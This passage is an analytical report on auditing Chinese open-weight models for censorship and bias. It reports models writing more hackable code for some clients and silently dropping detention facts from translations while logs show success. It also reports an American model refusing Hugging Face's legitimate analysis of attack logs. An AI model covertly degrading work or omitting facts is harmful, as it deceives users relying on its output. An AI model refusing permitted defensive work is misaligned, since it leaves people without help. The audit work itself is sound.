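Hirundo's modified Qwen3-Coder is the only one of these versions with published results for code written for politically sensitive clients. On the company's own set of 500 political questions, the share of answers with censorship, bias or propaganda fell from 46.6 to 4.0 percent. The three security gaps that Hirundo reported in the original model were no longer statistically significant. On ten other coding tasks, the modified model produced working apps and hackable apps about as often as the original.

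Luria presents this as proof that the security problem is in the weights. Hirundo had already established that by running the original model itself, with no company filter. The modified version is more useful for testing whether political tuning causes the problem, but the evidence that it does is weaker.

In the original model, apps for the American defence contractor were hackable 11 percentage points more often than those for the Chinese one. With 190 apps per client, even if a modified model closed this gap completely, the reduction would not be statistically significant (p ≈ 0.11). A gap that is significant before a change and not significant afterwards therefore doesn't prove that the change reduced it.

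In another comparison, the modified model still wrote significantly less secure apps for the American contractor than for the neutral client. Hirundo interprets this as the model now reacting to the type of organisation instead of the country. If so, political tuning did not fully explain the original gap between those two clients.

The security expert Bruce Schneier wanted more details about how Hirundo removed the bias (Schneier (2026), in *Bias in Qwen3-Coder Model*). They matter because extra training might make a model less sensitive to any client description, political or not. To check for this, Hirundo could create a placebo version by using the same procedure to remove an unrelated habit, such as a preference for certain recipes, and then repeat the security test. If the gap between the contractors also disappeared in the placebo version, removing political tuning would not explain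 the improvement.

Hirundo's results for decision models are more convincing in this respect, because the test used many more matched items and the change was larger. Its modification reduced the gap by 46 to 82 percent in 16 of the 17 models, and the other had almost no gap to begin with. The model that started with a gap of 23.1 points still had one of 9.7, larger than that of either Western model. Hirundo wrote the test and sells the modification, so other researchers still need to check these figures.

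### Tests for a modified version

Before using a modified version, an organisation should run the same non-chat audit on it and on the original, with the same software and settings. The test items should be new to whoever made the modification, since they may have adjusted the model until it passed a public test. The audit must also check for problems the modification may have introduced.

| Task | What to test | Signs of a problem |
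|---|---|---|
| Translation | Dissidents' essays and Chinese government statements | The model still omits facts from the essays, or changes official wording that a faithful translation should keep |
| Summarization | Important sensitive and control facts in the same articles | The summary restores the detentions but adds claims that the article doesn't contain |
| Drafting | Everyday documents that mention Taiwan, in Traditional Chinese, Simplified Chinese and English | The draft still includes an unrequested political statement, or now includes the opposite one |
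| Labelling | Matched applications, pairs of opposing statements and some harmful requests | The gap persists, the model says yes to everything more often, or it approves harmful requests |
| Code | The original clients, plus similar organisations in other countries | The security gap persists, moves to another client, or closes because all the code gets worse |

The organisation can also compare the two sets of files. Ko did this and found that the volunteers had changed only the parts of the weights they had declared and had left the template for formatting prompts unchanged. This comparison can reveal an added default prompt or an undeclared edit. But it can't show that a declared edit does only what its maker describes, because different training could have changed the same parts of the weights.

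Finally, the organisation needs a test large enough to check whether the remaining gap is within its limit, for example 5 percentage points. With 190 apps per client, about 60 percent of them hackable, the 95 percent confidence interval is the measured gap plus or minus about 10 points. Narrowing that to plus or minus 5 points would take about 740 apps per client. A measured gap of zero would then be reasonable evidence that the modified version meets the limit for that coding task and those two clients.

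## What a result means for deployment and for claims of neutrality

An omission rate means little until a buyer knows how many documents the model will handle, how many are sensitive and who relies on the output. Chinese open-weight models already do a lot of routine work outside China, some of it inside products whose vendors don't name the model.

### Who relies on these models

The chairmen of two US House committees spent seven months investigating American companies' use of Chinese models. In their report, which the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published in November, they warn that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing its origin.

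IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives examples from three companies. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States, and one of them summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had used 25 Chinese model families, spending at least $5,000 on each. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding platform, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The public found out only after an independent developer identified the base model, so a customer that prohibits Chinese models could have used one unknowingly.

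Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, so sales figures would miss both. But three companies are too few to show how common the practice is, and the chairmen call them "illustrative, not exhaustive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The chairmen also want a national effort to build American alternatives, which gives them a reason to stress how far Chinese models have spread.

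Broader measures vary because they count different things. The chairmen put the Chinese share of the past year's downloads from the leading open-model site at 41 percent. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) covers about 1,500 prominent language models from November 2023 to March 2026 and attributes 1.15 billion of 2.04 billion downloads (56 percent) to Chinese developers. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that six Chinese models handled 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter in one November week.

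None of these figures shows where the users are. Downloads are also a poor measure of use, as Lambert and Brand, who campaign for American open models, acknowledge. Automated software may download a model thousands of times, while a company with millions of customers may download it once. Token counts exaggerate the role of agents, which reread their own work many times. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) attributes 79 percent of November's tokens to agents, but only 21 percent of the requests.

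The best evidence on the use of Chinese open-weight models outside China comes from *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026), by an academic with no apparent stake in the answer. Dunivin searched 21 million scientific papers for language models that the researchers had used. Among 2026 papers that relied on a single model family, an estimated 9.2 percent of those with no visible link to China used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 37.1 percent of those with authors at Chinese institutions. These models are therefore a minority choice among scientists elsewhere, but not a rare one, and companies may choose differently.

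ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that censorship hasn't held Chinese models back abroad, contrary to what observers expected when Baidu launched its chatbot in 2023. Most buyers probably never see the censorship, because they compare models on price and on tasks like coding or customer support.

### How one omission travels

Suppose a company monitors Chinese news for foreign clients, and an article reports that a textile factory in Xinjiang closed for a week after police detained 40 workers.

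1. A translation model writes that the factory closed for a week and leaves out the detentions.
2. The company adds the English translation to its search index.
3. A client's analyst searches for detained factory workers. The search finds 12 other articles, but not this one, because its English text no longer mentions detentions.
4. A second model summarizes the 12 articles accurately, and the analyst reads the summary.

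Every part of the system appears to have worked. The translation software logged a success, the search returned a full page of results, and anyone who checks the summary against the 12 articles will find no mistakes. To notice the problem, the analyst would have to suspect that an article is missing. An open refusal in the first step would have done less damage, because it would have left an error in the log and someone could have sent the article to another model.

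Losses also add up when a summarizer works from translated text. In a hypothetical case, the translation model drops 14 percent of sensitive facts and 6 percent of other facts, and the summarizer then drops 40 percent of the sensitive facts it receives and 20 percent of the others. If the two steps fail independently, about 52 percent of the sensitive facts and 75 percent of the others survive both. If the same model does both jobs, many of the facts it drops in translation may be ones it would also have dropped in the summary, and the total loss would be smaller.

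The company can reduce the risk by indexing the Chinese original alongside the translation. It can also test the whole chain by adding articles that contain known facts and then searching for those facts. Auditing each model separately would miss losses caused by how the parts interact.

### Estimating the harm

The expected harm from a model's omissions is roughly the product of five factors: the volume of work, the share of that work that is sensitive, the extra omission rate, the share of omissions that matter, and the average harm from each omission that matters.

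| Input for the news-monitoring company | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Articles translated per month | 20,000 |
| Share containing an important sensitive fact | 2% |
| Extra omissions compared with the best alternative model | 8 percentage points |
| Share of those omissions that change a client's decision | 5% |
| Average cost of a decision made without the fact | $10,000 |

About 400 articles a month contain an important sensitive fact, and the model loses that fact in 32 more of them than the alternative would. The expected harm is:

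20,000 × 0.02 × 0.08 × 0.05 × $10,000 = $16,000 a month

If the audit's confidence interval for the omission rate runs from 3 to 13 points, the harm could be from $6,000 to $26,000. The last two inputs are even less certain, because few companies know how often a missing fact changes a decision.

The extra omission rate here compares how many facts each model would omit, which is mainly what a buyer needs to know. It differs from the difference-in-differences, which helps explain why a model omits facts. Suppose a Chinese model omits 14 percent of sensitive facts and 6 percent of control facts, while an American model omits 16 percent of both. Only the Chinese model shows a political pattern, but switching to the American one would lose more facts of both kinds.

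Even so, the political pattern can make the Chinese model worse for some clients. Random omissions across hundreds of articles still leave a fairly accurate picture of what is happening in Xinjiang, but if most of the missing facts are detentions, a client who reads every article will conclude that detentions are rare. The formula understates this harm because it adds up omissions as if they were unrelated.

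Sensitive material is much rarer in other work. Airbnb reportedly generates 250,000 support summaries a day. If one case in 10,000 mentioned something politically sensitive and the extra omission rate were again 8 points, the model would omit two more sensitive details a day. Most would be unimportant, such as a protest that delayed a guest's taxi, but it would matter a good deal if the model left out a guest's complaint that a host had turned away Uyghurs.

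### Bans by country of origin

Booz Allen wants the US government to block Chinese and other "untrusted" models by default from government systems and critical infrastructure. According to Bot Mutiny, the House chairmen's proposed ban covers government systems and contractors' work for federal agencies, with a few waivers, but only high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. Lawfare reports that Congress has already used an annual defence bill to order DeepSeek's models off Pentagon systems within 30 days.

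The main advantage of a ban is that it doesn't depend on an audit, which can miss things. Both reports also compare the situation to the spread of cheap Huawei and ZTE network equipment through the United States, which continued until Congress funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. The comparison fits some uses better than others. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

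Booz Allen adds that China keeps American models out of its own government, so a US ban would be symmetrical. That argument is about fairness between states, and a buyer can't use it to judge whether Qwen omits facts from translations.

Country of origin is only a rough guide to behaviour. In Booz Allen's own tests, a Chinese model had the lowest vulnerability score, and Ozerov found official Chinese terms for Taiwan in the output of an American image model. A ban is also hard to enforce if nobody knows which products contain a Chinese model. The chairmen therefore propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. The list would be useful even without a ban, because auditors can't compare a product with its base model unless they know which model that is.

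Replacing a Chinese open-weight model with a closed one would probably also cost more. Open-weight models handled 78 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in a late November week, but closed models still account for nearly three-quarters of spending. If both shares apply to the same period, a token from a closed model costs about ten times as much on average. Part of that gap reflects different kinds of work, as agents send a lot of repeated text at a discount. An American open-weight model would be a cheaper substitute, but the best one came tenth in the ranking that the chairmen cite, behind six Chinese models.

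A ban can also remove a tool that a company urgently needs. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) describes an attack on the model-sharing site by an autonomous AI agent. The company's security team first tried a leading American model, but its safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The team then used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to analyse more than 17,000 log entries. Attack logs contain little that a Chinese censor would care about, and because the model ran on the company's own servers, none of the data had to leave the company.

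The case is a good argument against a total ban on private use, but a weaker argument for Chinese models in particular. Hugging Face didn't name the American model, and it is unclear from the account whether the team tried an American open-weight model. Hugging Face's business is built on open models, and its chief executive has opposed restrictions on them.

### Testing, reviewing and modifying

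Booz Allen recommends that private companies restrict untrusted foreign models rather than ban them, using them for sensitive coding work only if the models have passed independent tests and the company has contractual controls and continuous monitoring. Booz Allen sells such testing. Contractual controls would be difficult for companies like Airbnb and DoorDash, which have no agreement with the developers whose models they downloaded.

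Testing each use separately fits the evidence better than a ban, because the same model can censor one task and not another. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong, but Naseh and colleagues saw no censorship when it translated sensitive articles. Such testing is expensive, because it may need hundreds of items for each task and language, and the company using the model has to repeat it after every update. A small business that chose a model because it was free is unlikely to pay for this.

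Human review can catch omissions that a test didn't predict, but only if the right documents are selected for review. The selection has to use the source text, because the translation may already have lost the sensitive passage. Suppose the news company's keyword filter picks out 1,000 Chinese articles a month, including 90 percent of the 400 that matter, and a bilingual reader charges $12 to check each translation. If the reader catches every omission, the company pays $12,000 a month to prevent $14,400 of harm. With an omission rate at the bottom of the range, the same spending would prevent $5,400 of harm.

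A second model can compare each of the 1,000 translations with the original, so that the reader checks only those it flags. If it catches 80 percent of the omissions and wrongly flags 5 percent of the translations without omissions, the reader has about 72 to check. Checking them costs under $900, plus the price of running the model, and prevents about $11,500 of harm. In this example, adding the second model is cheaper overall than full review unless it catches fewer than about one omission in five.

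The second model should come from a different developer, preferably in a different country, or it may overlook the same facts as the first. Lawfare notes that adopters already avoid depending on one country's models, so some companies would need few changes to do this. But an American checker may refuse to read a graphic account of torture, much as Hugging Face's first-choice model refused to examine an attack. The company should send any article that the checker refuses straight to the reader.

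A modified version keeps the original's low price and needs no extra step in daily use. But Ozerov found that although some modified Qwen models had less pro-China lean, the original's lean could "still creep out". A modified version therefore needs its own audit.

Which precautions make sense depends mostly on the material the model will process. A short test is probably enough for a travel company's support calls. A news-monitoring company has good reason to pay for a filter, a second model and a human reader. A defence agency may want to ban Chinese models because of espionage or dependence, and evidence about censorship would have little effect on its decision.

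### Four meanings of "neutral"

A developer or reseller may call a model neutral after an audit finds nothing wrong. "Neutral" can mean at least four things, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | What an audit can support | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't refuse | A refusal rate below a stated limit in the tasks tested | The completed work omits or softens facts |
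| It treats matched cases alike | A gap below a stated limit for the pairs tested | It treats both cases equally badly |
| It agrees with a reference model | How often, and on which subjects, the two differ | The reference model has its own slant |
| It favours no state's position | That it rarely adds certain listed positions in the tasks tested | It favours a state or a position that nobody tested |

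The first claim is the easiest to support and the least informative. In the image study by Yang and colleagues, the newest Chinese model refused 0.1 percent of prompts, less than any non-Chinese model in the test. But it missed or misstated expected facts in more than three-quarters of its responses, as did the other eight models.

The second claim is the most useful one an audit can support, as long as it states its limits. An honest statement of it might read: "In 400 matched news articles, translated from Chinese into English on our own servers, this version of the model omitted facts about detentions in China at most 3 percentage points more often than facts about detentions elsewhere." The auditor should also publish the omission rate for each group, because the difference could be small even if the model omits many facts from both.

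Agreement with a reference model is easy to measure but hard to interpret. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) built a library of recurring patterns in the internal calculations of four models (Llama, Mistral, Gemma and OLMo), then looked for activity in Qwen 2.5 that the library couldn't account for. This activity included patterns linked to emergency powers, the suspension of media during unrest, and law and order as a reason to limit individual rights.

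Strengthening or weakening these patterns changed how often Qwen refused political prompts and used law-and-order framing, without affecting 100 unrelated test items. That is good evidence that the patterns influence Qwen's output. But Wu and Che call the finding "panel-relative", meaning it describes only how Qwen differs from those four models. Adding DeepSeek to the panel might have made Qwen look more ordinary.

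No audit can fully establish the fourth claim, because it covers every state, subject and task, and because some questions may have no answer that all the states involved would accept as neutral. An auditor can support a much narrower claim, for example that a model did not add a statement about Taiwan's status to any of 500 hotel descriptions.

### The dispute over baselines

Any score for political lean needs a zero point, and people disagree about where to put it. Ozerov's scale runs from −1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most pro-China), and its definition of a pro-China answer depends partly on what looks positive from a Western liberal-democratic perspective. A mixed answer always scores 0. Readers of the results can choose whether to count a refusal as 0, count it as +1 or leave it out of the average. That choice could considerably change the score of a model that refuses often, as DeepSeek's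 latest does.

This approach is defensible because Ozerov states the perspective openly, and a buyer in a liberal democracy may want to know how far a model departs from it. Chinese models also don't automatically score badly on the scale. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and cited documentation by the United Nations and others.

The objection is that zero on this scale isn't necessarily neutral. If a well-documented fact is disputed only because a government denies it, a mixed answer gives the denial too much weight. Someone who values state authority more highly could also argue that a model at −1 is as slanted as one at +1.

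Separating facts from judgements would settle part of the dispute. A model that denies the documented police detention of a lawyer is wrong whatever the reader's politics. But whether the police should have the power to detain her is a political judgement, and an audit can only report which side the model takes. Ozerov's questions include both kinds, so separate scores would be more informative than a single average.

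American models aren't a neutral baseline either. Google's Gemini withheld answers about American politicians in the study by Noels and colleagues, and Ozerov found that some non-Chinese models occasionally repeat Chinese official narratives. A larger panel of reference models makes it easier to identify an unusual model, but the panel's average isn't necessarily neutral, because the models may have learned the same slant from the same web pages.

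### How far fidelity to the source can go

Many non-chat tasks arguably don't need a political baseline. If an article says that police detained 40 workers, a complete translation includes that detail. A Chinese official and a dissident could disagree about whether the report is true and still agree on whether the translation is complete. The same standard applies to official texts, so a translation that softens a government's slogans also fails.

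This works very well for missing names, numbers and events in translation, but less well for word choice. The Chinese name 西藏 can be translated as "Tibet" or "Xizang", and the Chinese government prefers "Xizang". Because both names refer to the same place, the source text doesn't determine which to use. If the client supplies a list of preferred terms, the auditor can check whether the model follows it.

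Requiring a summary to be faithful to its source rules out invented claims and changed facts. Raters must still judge which true facts are important enough to include, and their politics can affect the result. Using matched articles about other countries reduces this problem.

A draft often has no source text, but an auditor can check it against the instructions. If a hotel asks for a description of its rooms in Taipei, a sentence about sovereignty is a fault whether or not the reader agrees with it. An instruction to label applications as "high risk" gives the auditor much less to check against, unless the organisation defines the risk. In code, a missing login check is a defect regardless of politics, so the only political question is whether some clients get more defects than others.

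Even a perfect translation of a state newspaper repeats everything the newspaper got wrong. A company that relies on such translations therefore needs other sources, however good its model is.

### What US federal buyers now require

An executive order President Trump signed in July 2025 set two principles for language models the US government buys. "Truth-seeking" requires accuracy when a user asks for factual information or analysis. "Ideological neutrality" requires models to be nonpartisan tools and prohibits developers from deliberately building in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

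The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many federal agencies, drafted a contract clause on AI in 2026. In August, companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had serious objections to the draft, including to its "unbiased AI principles" and the possible exclusion of open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The GSA issued the clause around the start of October as a departure from existing regulations, ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) gives an effective date of 19 October and mentions changes that industry groups had requested. Later that month, the Pentagon issued guidance to its own buyers supporting the two unbiased AI principles (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on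 AI procurements*).

An audit of outputs can provide only part of the evidence needed to apply these principles. It can't show what a developer intended, which matters under the neutrality principle. A model that picked up official Chinese phrases from ordinary web pages might satisfy that principle and still write those phrases into an agency's documents. The truth-seeking principle is easier to test, but it concerns requests for facts or analysis, so it's unclear whether it covers a translation that leaves out a detention.

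The order also reflects one government's view of what counts as ideology, with diversity, equity and inclusion as an example. A purchasing rule is much less coercive than a law that binds every public AI service, but a developer that tuned a model to satisfy federal buyers could still end up with one that omits mentions of racial discrimination from its summaries. Whether or not anyone intended it, that would be state-aligned censorship in the same sense as a summary that omits a detention in Xinjiang. An auditor could test for it by running the same news reports about discrimination in the United States through the model before and after tuning, with matched reports from Brazil as controls.
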